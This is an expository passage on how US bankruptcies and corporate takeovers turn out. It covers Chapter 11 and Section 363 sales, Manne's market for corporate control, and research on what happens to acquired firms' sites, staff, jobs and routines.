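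### How American law keeps a bankrupt business running

Even after a large company files for bankruptcy, its business has a good chance of surviving. The United States has two main procedures, named after chapters of its bankruptcy law. Chapter 7 is liquidation, run by a court-appointed trustee who pays creditors in a fixed order of priority. *Asset Allocation in Bankruptcy* (Bernstein, Colonnelli and Iverson, 2019) reports that about 65% of American business bankruptcies start in Chapter 7, but most of those businesses are small.

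Large companies normally use Chapter 11. The company keeps operating while it draws up a plan for which assets it will keep, how it will restructure and what each group of creditors will receive. Creditors vote on the plan, which normally needs a two-thirds majority. They seldom reject it, because the company usually negotiates with them before the vote. A company can also liquidate under Chapter 11, as Chambers' *Insolvency 2025* (2025) explains, so readers can't tell from the chapter alone how a case ended.

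Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code allows a faster route, in which the company sells some or all of its assets before there is a plan. Gilson, Hotchkiss and Osborn (2015) describe the process in *Cashing out*. The company first signs a purchase agreement with one bidder, known as the stalking horse, whose offer sets a minimum price. The court approves rules for other bids and, if any arrive, the company holds an auction. A judge then decides, without a creditor vote, whether the sale has a legitimate business purpose and whether the company's condition justifies it.

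Most of the old debts stay behind, and the court order makes the sale very hard to challenge later, so the buyer no longer has to allow for hidden liabilities. This raises the most the buyer will pay, which is the ceiling in the worked example. A quick sale also helps when customers and staff are leaving.

But a quick auction can produce a low price. Rival bidders have less time than the stalking horse to examine the business, and the fee that the stalking horse receives if it loses can discourage them. A judge can also choose a lower bid. In the 2009 sale of the camera company Polaroid, the judge chose the second-highest bidder because it had a better record of managing bankrupt brands.

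### How large bankruptcies end

In the twelve months to June 2025, 117 companies with more than $100 million in assets filed for bankruptcy in the United States, and 32 of them had more than $1 billion (Cornerstone Research, *Trends in Large Corporate Bankruptcy and Financial Distress Midyear 2025*, 2025). The yearly averages since 2005 were 81 and 23.

Gilson and colleagues traced the outcomes of 350 listed companies that filed under Chapter 11 between 2002 and 2011:

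| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reorganized and emerged from bankruptcy | 237 | 67.7% |
| Sold as a working business | 75 | 21.4% |
| Liquidated, with no continuing business | 38 | 10.9% |

Some business therefore continued in 89% of cases. Investment firms and other financial buyers were the purchasers in about 40% of the whole-business sales, so many of these businesses were not absorbed by a competitor. Gilson and colleagues found no significant difference in later survival between companies that reorganized and those bought by financial buyers.

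Waldock examined 772 large non-financial companies that filed for bankruptcy between 2004 and 2017, using statements managers made on the first day of the case. About two-thirds planned to reorganize, and the rest planned to sell nearly everything, either as a working business or in liquidation. Excluding cases with major lawsuits, only about 5% of the sample planned to reorganize but were liquidated. Nearly all companies that entered bankruptcy with an agreed plan emerged from it, while 15% of those that still had to negotiate one were liquidated. Retailers were the most likely to be liquidated.

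More recent figures on what bankrupt companies intend are similar. Khan and Longoria (2025) counted 695 American bankruptcy filings in 2024, including those of much smaller companies. In 62.7% of them, the company sought reorganization, the highest share since at least the start of the century. But S&P Global (2025) found that only three of 13 financial companies that went bankrupt in the first half of 2025 sought reorganization. Financial firms depend on clients and lenders who can leave within days, so they may have little left to reorganize.

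*Bankruptcy Goes Private* (Roe and Simkovic, 2024) provides the newest long-run data on bankruptcy outcomes for listed companies with assets of more than about $370 million in 2023 dollars. Nearly 70% of those that went bankrupt in the 1980s emerged as companies that still published accounts, compared with fewer than 20% in the 2010s. Yet 223 of the 408 companies that filed in the 2010s, or 55%, continued as separate businesses. The other 45% includes both companies that were liquidated and companies that a buyer absorbed.

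A company can emerge from bankruptcy and fail again. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid emerged in August 2024 after its senior creditors exchanged debt for shares, but it filed again in May 2025, according to the finance-training site IB Interview Questions. Researchers who counted only the outcome of each company's first bankruptcy would record Rite Aid as a successful reorganization.

Scholars disagree about whether the growth of whole-business sales is good. The law professors Douglas Baird and Robert Rasmussen argued that reorganization had lost most of its purpose because entire firms can now be sold on the market. *Bankruptcy Fire Sales* disputes this with evidence that reorganization remains essential for large listed companies. One worry is that lenders with collateral will force a quick sale that covers their own loans, even if a slower process would raise more for everyone else.

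Gilson and colleagues found that companies with more debt of this kind were more likely to be sold as working businesses but no more likely to be broken up. Creditors as a whole did not recover less from such sales than from reorganizations. But Gilson and colleagues did not test whether the prices were fair, and they cite evidence that acquirers' shareholders gain more from buying distressed firms than from buying healthy ones. Lenders' pressure may therefore affect who gets the money more than whether the business survives.

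Unlike ordinary takeovers, whole-business sales in bankruptcy become more common in downturns. Gilson and colleagues link this to borrowing costs. In a crisis, interest rates rise more for risky borrowers than for sound ones, so a strong buyer can finance the business more cheaply than the bankrupt company could. Chapter 11 may also soften the effect of a recession by giving a company time to reorganize, so that it does not have to find a buyer in the worst year. In *Macroeconomic instability and corporate failure*, Higson, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2009) compared the United States with Britain, which had no equivalent procedure, and argued that a reorganization system can keep liquidations from rising and falling with the economy.

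### A newspaper chain and an investment bank

McClatchy, the American publisher that owned the *Miami Herald* and the *Sacramento Bee*, stayed in business after its bankruptcy, and its newspapers kept publishing. It filed in February 2020 with $703 million in debt and a pension fund that was $805 million short. According to ElevenFlo's *McClatchy*, the investment firm Chatham bought substantially all of the company's assets in a Section 363 sale for $312 million, about a fifth of those two obligations combined. A federal agency took over the pensions of more than 24,000 people, and the founding family lost control after 163 years.

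The investment bank Lehman Brothers, by contrast, was broken up. Soon after filing for bankruptcy in September 2008, it sold virtually all of its personnel and systems to the British bank Barclays, according to Alvarez & Marsal (2016), the firm that ran the wind-down. The Japanese bank Nomura took over much of its business in Asia and Europe. Lehman was left with a large estate of loans, property and legal claims, but without most of the people who had managed it.

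Alvarez & Marsal, which managed the wind-down, wrote the property portfolio down to $7 billion and needed up to three years to sort out who had a claim on what. It sold assets gradually to avoid the low prices of a rushed sale. This is the firm's own account, but it shows that a liquidation can take years and still pass working teams to other firms.

### What happens to the buildings

Liquidated firms are hard to compare with reorganized ones because they were probably in worse condition to begin with. To address this, Bernstein and colleagues used the fact that American courts assign bankruptcy cases to judges at random. Some judges are more willing than others to convert a Chapter 11 case into a Chapter 7 liquidation. For some firms, the judge therefore determined the outcome, and similar firms assigned to other judges serve as a comparison.

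The data cover 129,000 business sites of 28,000 bankrupt firms. Five years after the filing, sites of liquidated firms were 17.4% less likely to be occupied than sites of reorganized firms, even counting new businesses that had moved in. The liquidated firms' sites also had fewer workers on average.

The difference depended on who else could use the building. Liquidated sites were just as likely to be in use as those of reorganized firms where many similar businesses operated nearby, but over 30% less likely where there were few. Poor access to finance had a similar effect, because new users are often local firms that need to borrow. Bernstein and colleagues also found that liquidation did not lead to better use in places with many potential users, which suggests that reorganization was not simply keeping buildings in the hands of failing firms.

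Reorganization also moved many assets to new users. *Asset Reallocation in Bankruptcy* (2015), an earlier draft by the same researchers, reported that the bankrupt firm had left nearly 80% of all the sites after five years. Almost a third of the sites that went through Chapter 11 were vacant by then, according to a summary by Stanford Graduate School of Business. A company's survival through bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence that a particular shop or plant will stay open.

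The bankrupt firms averaged about 170 workers, so most were far smaller than the companies in the other bankruptcy studies, and buildings are only one kind of asset. But the reason the sites were empty applies to large firms too. A steelworks or car plant has few possible users, and the fewer there are, the more its owners or creditors stand to lose by selling it separately from the business that runs it.

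## Do takeovers discipline managers?

Top managers usually lose their jobs when their company is taken over, but there is little evidence that they had done a worse job than other managers. The American legal scholar Henry Manne argued in 1965 that takeovers remove bad managers and push the rest to do better. If he was right, an acquisition at least takes power away from people who used it badly, even though the company's assets pass to a new owner.

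### Manne's argument

In the early 1960s, economists and lawyers saw mergers mainly as a threat to competition. McChesney (1999), in *Manne, Mergers, and the Market for Corporate Control*, explains that Manne treated them instead as purchases of control, which is valuable because whoever has it can replace the managers. Manne called the competition among buyers for the right to run companies the market for corporate control. The argument has four steps:

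1. Poor management lowers a company's share price, because investors expect smaller profits.
2. The low price attracts buyers who think they could run the company better.
3. One of them buys enough shares to take control and replaces the managers.
4. Managers of other companies see the danger and try to keep their own share prices high.

Suppose a company's shares trade at $70 but would be worth $100 under better managers. A buyer who pays $90 a share gives the shareholders $20 more than the market price and keeps a gain of $10, minus the cost of the bid. In his Reason article *In Defense of the Corporate Coup*, Manne later called such offers the shareholders' main protection against poor management, since most own too few shares to remove the managers themselves.

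The legal review *Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?* describes a problem with takeovers that the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart pointed out in 1980. A small shareholder who expects a takeover to raise the share price to $100 does better by keeping their shares than by selling at $90. If all shareholders reason this way, the buyer must offer close to $100 and has nothing to gain from bidding.

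The threat also leaves managers some room to underperform. According to the same review, buyers in 1990–2010 paid an average of 36% above the market price, which would be about $95 for the $70 shares. At that price, a buyer would profit only if better managers could raise the shares' value above $95, so the existing managers could waste about a quarter of the company's potential value before a bid became worthwhile. But the premium is not fixed, and a buyer who expected a smaller improvement would offer less.

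### Were the targets badly run?

Agrawal and Jaffe (2003), in *Do Takeover Targets Underperform?*, examined the operating results and share returns of a large sample of targets and found little evidence of poor performance before the acquisition, even in the takeovers most likely to have been aimed at replacing bad managers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' British results also fit Manne's account poorly, because companies with more cash flow were more likely to be acquired.

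Share prices are an imperfect test of management because investors who expect a takeover push them up in advance, which can make a badly run company look healthier than it is. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Alex Edmans and colleagues found this effect large enough to hide most of the link between a low share price and a takeover. But the effect cannot fully explain Agrawal and Jaffe's result, because they found no clear weakness in operating performance either.

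Manne's defenders have better evidence on hostile takeovers, in which a bidder tries to buy a company against its board's wishes. Lehn (1999) writes in *Some Observations on Henry Manne's Contributions to Financial Economics* that the targets of these bids generally had low share prices relative to the book value of their assets, and that many had spent spare cash on projects that lost money. The two sets of findings are compatible if most acquisitions are friendly and only a minority are attempts to replace bad managers.

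Hannah's finding that many of the large firms that disappeared were sold cheaply is not necessarily further support for Manne, because a company can lose value when its market shrinks, even if its managers do their jobs well.

### Who leaves after a takeover

Top managers leave much more often after a takeover than before it. *Beyond the shareholders* (Golubov, 2025) reviews American studies of these departures. Several cover tender offers, in which a buyer makes a public offer directly to the shareholders.

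| Sample | Period | Departures from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Tender offers | 1958–1984 | 42% of chief executives within a year, compared with 9–10% a year before |
| 279 tender offers | 1979–1998 | 51% of chief executives in the three years after, compared with 30% in the three years before |
| 182 targets | 1980–1986 | 55% of chief executives within a year of the bid |
| 311 mergers | Late 1990s | 66% of chief executives within a year, and a third of the rest in the second year |
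| About 1,000 mergers | 2000–2017 | 88.6% of senior managers |

In 311 mergers of the late 1990s, about 77% of the targets' chief executives had left within two years. In Britain between the world wars, by contrast, two-thirds of a target's directors on average stayed on its board, according to research cited in *From balanced enterprise to hostile takeover* (Johnston, Segrestin and Hatchuel, 2018).

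The people who ran the target usually lose control of it, so the third step of Manne's argument is well supported. But a combined company needs only one chief executive, so good managers lose their positions too. If targets perform about as well as other companies, most of these departures are not punishment for running a company badly.

Many of those who leave also receive large payments. Chief executives in the late-1990s sample who got no executive post in the merged company received about $5 million more in cash than those who did, and many targets' chief executives are close to retirement anyway. Lower-ranking executives may suffer more. In the most recent sample, departing managers took an average of 1.38 years to find another job, and that job was nearly a full rank lower.

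Payments to managers who lose their jobs in a takeover can make the takeover easier, because managers who expect no such payment have a strong reason to oppose the bid, even if it offers shareholders a good price.

### Hostile bids and defenses

Hostile bids matter most to Manne's argument because a bad manager has little reason to welcome a buyer. Such bids have never made up a large share of acquisitions. According to Manne's article in Reason, 94 of 2,400 American mergers in 1982 involved a tender offer, and not all tender offers are hostile.

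Since the 1980s, hostile takeovers have partly given way to pressure from activist investors, who buy a stake and push the board to sell the company to someone else. *Activism Mergers* (Boyson, Gantchev and Shivdasani, 2015) found that companies were six to eight times as likely to receive a takeover bid when activist hedge funds ran campaigns at them as when the same funds held shares passively. Counting only hostile bids would therefore understate how much outside pressure managers face.

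The history of British takeovers shows how much this pressure depends on law and on who owns the shares. Before the Second World War, mergers needed the agreement of both boards. The Companies Act 1948 gave shareholders the right to remove directors by a simple majority, and Johnston and colleagues see this as an important cause of the hostile bids that followed. *Spending Less Time with the Family* (Franks, Mayer and Rossi, 2004) identifies the first as Charles Clore's 1953 bid for the shoe chain J. Sears.

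Within 15 years, about 7.5% of listed British companies had issued shares with unequal voting rights. If a founder holds 10% of a company's shares and each carries ten votes, while every other share carries one, the founder has 100 of every 190 votes, or about 53%. The outside investors then own 90% of the company but cannot sell control of it. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares of this kind.

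Other British companies relied on a friendly shareholder to deter hostile bids. The brewer Whitbread, for example, bought large stakes in several local breweries so that hostile bidders could not easily take them over, an arrangement known as the Whitbread umbrella.

Franks and colleagues found that these defenses had virtually disappeared in Britain by the 1980s. Pension funds, insurers and other institutions had become major shareholders, and they worked with the stock exchange to keep companies with such defenses from raising new capital. In 1968, the new Takeover Panel also began requiring anyone who had acquired 30% of a company to offer the same price to all its shareholders.

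In the United States, managers have more say in takeovers. Many states, including Delaware, allow a board to use a poison pill, which lets all shareholders except the bidder buy new shares cheaply once the bidder's stake passes a certain level. This makes the takeover so expensive that the bidder usually has to negotiate with the board. In much of continental Europe, a hostile bid often has no chance. Franks and colleagues report that in most listed Austrian, German and Italian companies, a single block of shares carried a majority of the votes.

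Managers can also use competition law as a defense. In 1981, Mobil offered up to $126 a share for Marathon, an oil company whose shares had been selling at $64. Marathon's executives won a court order against Mobil on antitrust grounds and arranged a friendly sale to US Steel. Marathon lost its independence anyway, but its managers had a say in who bought it.

### Does the threat change behavior?

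The fourth step of Manne's argument is the hardest to test, because managers who improve a company in time may never receive a bid. Cambridge Judge Business School gives the example of Whitbread, which decided in 2018 to sell its Costa Coffee chain to fend off a bidder who had proposed the same thing.

Boyson and colleagues found more systematic evidence. When a bid for a company targeted by an activist investor failed, the company's shares still rose substantially over the long term, and its operations and financial policies improved. Its managers had apparently made changes even though ownership stayed the same. The activist was still putting pressure on them, so the failed bid may not fully explain these gains.

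Companies with strong takeover defenses tend to have lower market values relative to their assets, according to research cited in *Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?* Manne would predict this, but managers of weak companies also have more reason to adopt defenses.

Lehn reports that, in a study of American banks, ownership became more concentrated after states passed laws that made bank takeovers harder. A large shareholder has more reason than a small one to watch the managers, so concentrated ownership may partly replace the threat of a takeover as a way to discipline them.

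### Other reasons to buy a company

Takeovers discipline managers only to the extent that buyers choose badly run companies. There are at least four other reasons to buy one.

**Gains from combining.** Two companies may be worth more together even if both are well run. Golubov gives the example of a mine that needs another company to build a railway before it can ship its output. Each company may hesitate to invest because the other could later demand better terms, and a merger removes that risk. Shared production can also cut costs, as when Volkswagen uses the same components in cars from several of the brands it has bought.

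A company can buy a rival to gain market power, so that the two no longer have to compete on price. *The Merger Mystery* (Meeks and Meeks, 2022) gives American airlines as an example. The industry lost about $60 billion between 2000 and 2008. After four large mergers between 2008 and 2013, four airlines controlled more than 80% of domestic capacity, and the industry earned $75 billion from 2009 to 2017.

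Stock-market tests have given less support to this explanation. If a merger lets a whole industry raise prices, rivals' shares should rise when it is announced and fall when regulators try to stop it. Golubov describes a study of 259 mergers from 1963 to 1978 in which rivals' shares rose somewhat at the announcement but did not fall when regulators objected. The shares may have risen because investors expected the rivals to make profitable changes too. But a later study of American factories found large price increases after mergers and no clear gains in efficiency.

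A company with overvalued shares can gain by using them to buy another company. Suppose an acquirer has 100 shares that trade at $10 but are really worth $6. It issues 30 new shares to buy a target worth $300. The combined company is worth $900, or about $6.92 a share, so the acquirer's original shareholders gain even though neither business has improved. The target's shareholders give up a company worth $300 for shares worth about $208.

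Savor and Lu (2012), in *Do Stock Mergers Create Value for Acquirers?*, tested this by comparing completed mergers with ones that failed for outside reasons. Companies that had bid with shares did significantly worse afterwards if the deal failed, especially if their shares had been expensive. Cash bids showed no such difference. Overvaluation also helps explain why mergers are common when share prices are high, whereas Manne's argument implies that they should be more common when companies are cheap.

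Managers have a reason to want a larger company, because running one usually brings higher pay. Golubov describes research finding that about a third of American chief executives have pay explicitly linked to company size. Those with bonuses for growth were more likely to make acquisitions, particularly ones large enough to reach the bonus target.

In a sample of 370 relatively large acquisitions from 1993 to 2000, about three-quarters of the acquirers' chief executives ended up financially better off. New grants of shares and options more than made up for any losses on the ones they already held. Large investments in new plants and equipment did not bring the same rewards, so these executives had a personal reason to prefer acquisitions. They were also no more likely than usual to lose their jobs.

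### What acquirers gain

If buyers mainly replaced bad managers with better ones, acquisitions should usually make companies more profitable. Meeks and Meeks reviewed several dozen studies from ten countries. Only about a fifth of the studies found that the average deal, or most deals, raised the combined companies' profits or produced gains for the acquirers' shareholders.

One of the largest studies covers all 4,450 American acquisitions worth more than $100 million that larger companies completed between 2002 and 2017. Over the next two years, the acquirers' shareholders earned an average of 5.3% less than those of similar companies that made no acquisition. In another study, of a four-year merger wave, acquirers lost an estimated $240 billion, or 12 cents for every dollar spent. The targets' shareholders gained from the premiums, but their gains were $134 billion smaller than the acquirers'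 losses.

Golubov reaches a more favorable conclusion from share prices around the announcement. The combined value of acquirer and target rose by 7.4% on average in an older sample of tender offers and by 1.8% in a larger, more recent one. Most of this gain goes to the target's shareholders when the target is listed. Acquirers usually gain when they buy unlisted companies and tend to lose when they buy listed ones with their own shares.

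These results conflict partly because they measure different things. Announcement returns show what investors expect from a deal, and investors can be wrong. Long-term returns include what happened later, but judging a deal by them requires an estimate of how the acquirer would have done without it. Savor and Lu's findings suggest that some acquirers would have done even worse because their shares were overpriced, so a 5.3% shortfall does not mean that the acquisitions destroyed that much value. It is still hard to argue from these returns that acquisitions usually improve management greatly.

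Meeks and Meeks began studying mergers after one of them, while auditing companies that had recently changed hands, saw budget cuts, frightened staff and flat or falling profits. They argue in *The merger mystery* that mergers continue because weaknesses at several points in the process reinforce one another. For example, executives earn more by running larger companies, and investment banks earn most of their advisory fees only if the deal goes through. Those fees came to an estimated $33.4 billion worldwide in 2024, according to Golubov.

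### Who disciplines the acquirer?

In a takeover, the acquired company's managers lose their independence and the buyer's managers gain more to control. Managers of small and medium-sized companies have reason to fear a buyer, but managers of very large ones have less. Each acquisition they make can also make their own company harder to buy.

A takeover replaced managers at NatWest, but not at Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), the smaller bank that bought it. RBS's chief executive, Fred Goodwin, bought NatWest in 2000 and cut 18,000 jobs. Earnings per share rose by more than 70% within two years, and Meeks and Meeks count the deal as a success for shareholders at the time. Goodwin kept buying, and by 2008 RBS was the world's largest bank by assets. No rival had bid for RBS before it nearly collapsed that year, and Goodwin left when the British government rescued it.

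Manne's defenders reply that if a company makes bad acquisitions, its share price falls and it becomes a target itself. Mitchell and Lehn (1990), in *Do Bad Bidders Become Good Targets?*, found evidence for this among 1,158 American companies in the 1980s. Acquisitions had significantly reduced the share prices of acquirers that later became targets and raised the share prices of those that did not.

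*Firm size and the effectiveness of the market for corporate control* (Offenberg, 2009) examined nearly 8,000 acquisitions from 1980 to 1999 and found that size did not protect bad acquirers. Larger companies were more likely than smaller ones to become the target of a disciplinary takeover. In a thesis of the same title, Offenberg found that large companies that became targets had made significantly worse acquisitions than other large companies, but found no such difference among small companies.

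This is direct evidence that large companies face discipline too, but it has limits. A large company in a sample of thousands is not necessarily a giant, and giants had a much lower risk of takeover in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data. Both American studies also include the 1980s, when hostile takeovers were unusually common.

Other researchers have taken the poor returns of large acquirers as a sign that their managers are overconfident or badly supervised. Schneider and Spalt (2022) dispute this, using American takeovers from 1981 to 2014. Small acquirers did better than large ones when they bought unlisted companies but worse when they bought listed ones, which poor supervision at large companies would not explain. Part of the difference arises because returns are measured as a percentage of the acquirer's value. A loss of $10 million takes 10% off the value of a $100 million company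 but only 0.1% off a $10 billion one, so percentage returns are a poor guide to which managers make better decisions.

Even when a bad acquirer becomes a target, the effect on power depends on who buys it. If a still larger company buys it, the assets pass to managers who are even harder to remove. A buyer who breaks the company up has the opposite effect. Mitchell and Lehn found that the acquisitions that had lost the most value were the ones companies later sold, either after such a breakup takeover or in a restructuring meant to prevent one.

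## What survives inside the acquirer?

Three years after an acquisition, the buyer usually still runs a little more than half of the target's plants, shops and offices. The target's staff leave faster than people the buyer hired directly. The target's routines are also harder to transfer than its property. In a small share of acquisitions, best documented in the drug industry, the buyer stops developing the product it bought.

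### Plants, shops and offices

*Post-merger restructuring and the boundaries of the firm* (Maksimovic, Phillips and Prabhala, 2011) tracked American factories after takeovers. Within three years, acquirers of whole firms had sold 27% of the target's plants and closed 19%. *Agglomeration and Post-Merger Restructuring* (Harford, Piotrowski and Qian, 2024) covered all industries, tracking 110,423 business sites after 3,973 deals in which listed American companies bought other American firms.

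| Sites of the target after three years | Kept | Sold | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, 1981–2000 | 54% | 27% | 19% |
| All industries, 1998–2016 | 54% | 15% | 31% |

A shop or a rented office is cheaper to abandon than a factory, which may be why closures are more common in the second sample. Neither row includes a comparison with sites that nobody bought. Roughly one American business site in ten closes in an ordinary year, according to Census Bureau statistics, and at that rate 27% would close within three years without any takeover. The Census figure includes many small, young businesses, which close more often than the branches of an established company. Takeovers probably do cause extra closures, but far fewer than the full 31%.

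Targets with 26 to 50 sites lost a larger share of them than targets with more than 50. Acquirers kept 42% of the sites in the first group and 56% in the second, compared with 62% when the target had five or fewer.

Harford and colleagues also found that when a firm bought a competitor, a target site in a city where the buyer already had one was 5.4 percentage points more likely to close than a site elsewhere. The buyer was also 2.9 points less likely to sell it, probably because a sale could strengthen a local rival. When the target was in a supplier's or customer's industry, the buyer was 6.6 points more likely to keep a nearby site. Buyers of competitors had less reason to close nearby sites in industries where neighbors benefit from sharing suppliers or ideas.

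Staff at a closed site rarely moved to the buyer's site across town. The merged company's employment in that city fell in 90% of cases, and in 57% it fell by the number of people who had worked at the closed site.

Maksimovic and colleagues found that the plants acquirers kept became more productive, while the plants they sold did not. Acquirers may have improved the plants they kept, or they may have been good at picking plants that were about to improve. Other evidence suggests that at least some of the change comes from the new owner. Golubov describes work by Li on 1,430 American deals from 1981 to 2002, in which acquired plants still produced as much as before with fewer workers and less investment.

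### Selling the business again

Many buyers eventually sell what they bought, sometimes long after the first three years of ownership. Kaplan and Weisbach's *The Success of Acquisitions* (1992) followed 271 large American acquisitions completed between 1971 and 1982 and found that the buyers had disposed of almost 44% of the targets by the end of 1989. Porter's *From Competitive Advantage to Corporate Strategy* (1987) studied 33 large American companies from 1950 to 1986 and found that, on average, they had given up more than half of the businesses they had bought in industries new to them.

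These studies cover a period when many companies bought businesses unrelated to their own. In Kaplan and Weisbach's sample, buyers were almost four times as likely to dispose of an unrelated target as a related one. The lower rate of sales in Harford and colleagues' data may partly reflect a change in the kinds of deals companies make. But Harford and colleagues left out 311 deals between firms in unrelated industries, so their 15% figure probably understates how often buyers sell the firms they acquire.

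An acquisition can succeed even if the acquirer later sells the business. Kaplan and Weisbach judged only 34% to 50% of the disposals they could classify to be unsuccessful. In other cases the acquirer may have repaired the business and sold it at a profit, or found a buyer who had more use for it. The business continues either way, but if it lost its own computer systems, purchasing department or sales force under the first acquirer, it has to rebuild them or adopt those of its next owner.

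### Who stays

A buyer owns the factories and patents it acquires, but the employees can leave. *Organizational Mismatch* (Kim, 2020) uses US Census records to measure how many leave after an acquisition. Kim compared acquired workers with people whom the same buyer had hired individually in the same year, matching the two groups by earnings, age and gender. A comparison with the buyer's existing staff would be misleading, because new employees leave more often than established ones in any company. The sample covers 3,700 high-tech startups acquired between 1990 and 2011, with 230,000 acquired workers and 1.6 million ordinary hires.

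In the first year after the acquisition, 34% of the acquired workers left, compared with 12% of the ordinary hires. The gap became much smaller over the next two years, apparently because people who fitted in badly found out early. These figures exclude founders, the earliest employees, and the roughly one in ten acquired workers who did not stay with the buyer for two quarters. If that last group is included, about 59 of every 100 acquired workers were still there after the first year.

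Kim's explanation is that acquired workers, unlike ordinary hires, did not choose their new employer. To test this, Kim measured what share of the people who left each company before the acquisition had joined young companies, taking a high share as a sign that the company attracted people who liked working at startups. Acquired workers were more likely to leave when this share was higher at their old employer than at the buyer. Ordinary hires who had made the same kind of move were not more likely to leave, presumably because they had known what to expect. High earners were especially likely to leave after an acquisition, since they could more easily find other jobs.

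The records do not distinguish resignations from dismissals, but acquired workers who left were about as likely to become unemployed as ordinary hires who left, so dismissals probably do not explain most of the gap. *Acquired employees versus hired employees* (Ng and Stuart, 2022) also found much higher turnover among acquired employees, using more than 30 million résumés and two decades of acquisitions of venture-backed companies.

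The startups in Kim's sample had only about 60 of these workers each. In a target with thousands of employees, many people may notice little change in their daily work at first, and fewer of them may leave.

The losses also depend on what the buyer does. Kim (2024), in *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, found a smaller gap between acquired workers and ordinary hires when the founders stayed, when the workers had been at the target for a long time, and when the buyer ran the target as a separate unit.

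People who leave an acquired company can take its know-how to new companies. In 1986, the American drug company Lilly bought Hybritech, a biotechnology company in San Diego, to enter the market for diagnostic tests. Most of Hybritech's senior managers soon left because the two companies' cultures clashed, according to Recruiting News Network's *The Challenge of Retaining Startup Talent After an Acquisition* (2024). Many former employees founded companies nearby, including Amylin and Nanogen. Lilly sold Hybritech to Beckman Instruments in the mid-1990s, and the Hybritech name survives on a blood test for prostate cancer.

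Hybritech is an unusually famous example of a broader pattern. Kim (2022), in *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship*, found that acquisitions substantially raise the rate at which a startup's employees start companies. One reason may be that the new owner has other priorities and does not pursue the employees' ideas.

### Jobs and wages

In larger takeovers, the number of jobs falls by much less than these departure rates might suggest, presumably because companies replace many of the people who leave. Golubov's survey includes several estimates:

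| Study | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Li, plants of listed American targets | Similar plants that nobody acquired | 2.1% fewer jobs, 0.5% lower wages |
| Dessaint, Golubov and Volpin, takeovers worth at least $50 million in 21 developed economies | Companies that did not merge | 5.8% fewer jobs in the merged company |
| Lagaras, individual workers in Brazil, 2004–2012 | Not given in the survey | About 5% lower earnings for the target's workers |

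Office staff and others not directly involved in production lost more jobs than production workers. At the plants Li studied, the number of non-production workers fell by 5.9%. This is consistent with buyers saving money by merging departments that both companies have, such as accounting and personnel.

In Brazil, the entire loss of earnings fell on workers who left involuntarily, and it was concentrated among managers, older workers and people with fewer skills. The average loss of 5% therefore combines much larger losses for some people with none for many others. Skilled workers can also gain. Ouimet and Zarutskie, also in Golubov's survey, found that buyers of companies that emphasized their skilled workforce were more likely to keep the high earners and gave them larger raises.

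Golubov warns against blaming a merger for every lost job. Companies often merge because their business is already in trouble, so some of the jobs would have disappeared anyway. A company can also shrink by hiring fewer people, without dismissing anyone.

### Routines as an organization's memory

An acquired company can keep most of its buildings and jobs and still lose much of what it knew how to do. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that a company stores most of its working knowledge in its routines and preserves those routines mainly by using them. Files and manuals help, but nobody could run the company from them alone.

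Much of this knowledge is unwritten because the people who have it can't fully put it into words. An experienced machine operator may hear that a tool is about to fail without being able to describe the sound. The knowledge is also spread among many people, each of whom knows only part of the routine. At a bank, for example, a branch manager recommends a loan, a credit officer checks it and a committee approves it. The credit officer may have learned over the years which managers are too optimistic, which helps the bank make better decisions than it would by following its written rules alone. If the officer leaves or starts reviewing loans from unfamiliar branches, the bank makes worse decisions even though its rules haven't changed.

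Nelson and Winter also described a routine as a kind of truce. The people in an organization have competing interests, and over time they come to accept who decides what and how hard each of them has to work. A merger reopens those questions, because the two groups have settled them differently and now have to agree.

For these reasons, a routine is hard to move even when everyone wants to preserve it. A company copying one of its own factories can send experienced staff to the new site and compare the copy with the original whenever something goes wrong. An acquirer that dissolves the target's departments can't make that comparison, because it loses the original before it knows whether the copy works.

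Acquirers often don't want to copy the target's routines. They already have ways of paying staff, approving spending and running computer systems, and keeping two versions of each would be expensive. UBS, for example, moved Credit Suisse's clients to its own systems.

Acquired factories can do better because the buyer's routines replace their old ones. In research on American factories that Golubov reviews, Bai, Jin and Serfling found that companies with more structured management tend to buy companies with less of it. The acquired factories then adopt more structured practices, and those that change their practices tend to become more productive. Guadalupe, Kuzmina and Thomas found something similar in Spain, where manufacturers bought by foreign companies invested more in new machines and new ways of organizing production.

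### When integration damages what the buyer wanted

Replacing the target's routines is riskier when the buyer acquired it for an ability the buyer lacked. To use the target's knowledge across the whole company, the buyer has to combine the two organizations, but this can break up the teams that have the knowledge.

Puranam, Singh and Zollo studied this problem in large companies that bought small technology companies (*Organizing for Innovation*, 2006). Targets that had not yet launched a product were less likely to introduce one if the buyer merged them into its own organization. For targets that had already launched one, the harm was temporary. A company with a finished product has already turned much of its knowledge into designs and specifications, which are easier to hand over than an unfinished project.

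*Acqui-hires*, a study of companies bought mainly for their people, found that buyers were more likely to keep the team together and give its founder a senior position when the target's know-how was disruptive. Founders were more likely to leave early when the form of integration did not suit the kind of know-how.

One early employee of an acquired startup told Kim that the buyer's processes, language and rules took months to learn. The employee also found the incentives reversed, because the large company put avoiding mistakes first, while the startup had taken risks to get results. Even a routine that suits the buyer can make the startup's staff worse at the work they were acquired to do. Experience seems to help, since Kim found that companies that bought startups repeatedly became better at keeping the acquired employees.

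Patent data show mixed effects on research. A study by Valentini, cited by Golubov, looked at 159 deals among American makers of medical devices and photographic equipment. The companies obtained more patents after an acquisition, but the patents tended to be less original and less influential. In the drug industry, inventors from acquired companies became significantly less productive, according to research by Ornaghi and Cassi cited in Buccirossi, Marrazzo and colleagues (2024), *Ex-post evaluation*.

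But mergers can produce knowledge that neither company had before. In another study that Golubov reviews, Li and Wang examined 942 mergers between listed American companies. Inventors from the two sides began to work together more often than inventors at similar companies that had not merged, and their joint patents were more valuable than those of teams from only one side. Such teams can form only if people from the target stay long enough.

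### Buying a product to stop it

A buyer sometimes gains most by stopping the target's main project. Suppose a drug company earns 100 from a medicine, and a startup is developing a rival medicine that will cost 20 to finish. If the startup succeeds, it will earn 50 and the drug company's earnings will drop to 60. If the drug company owned both medicines, it would earn 115 in total, because the new one would take many of its customers from the old one.

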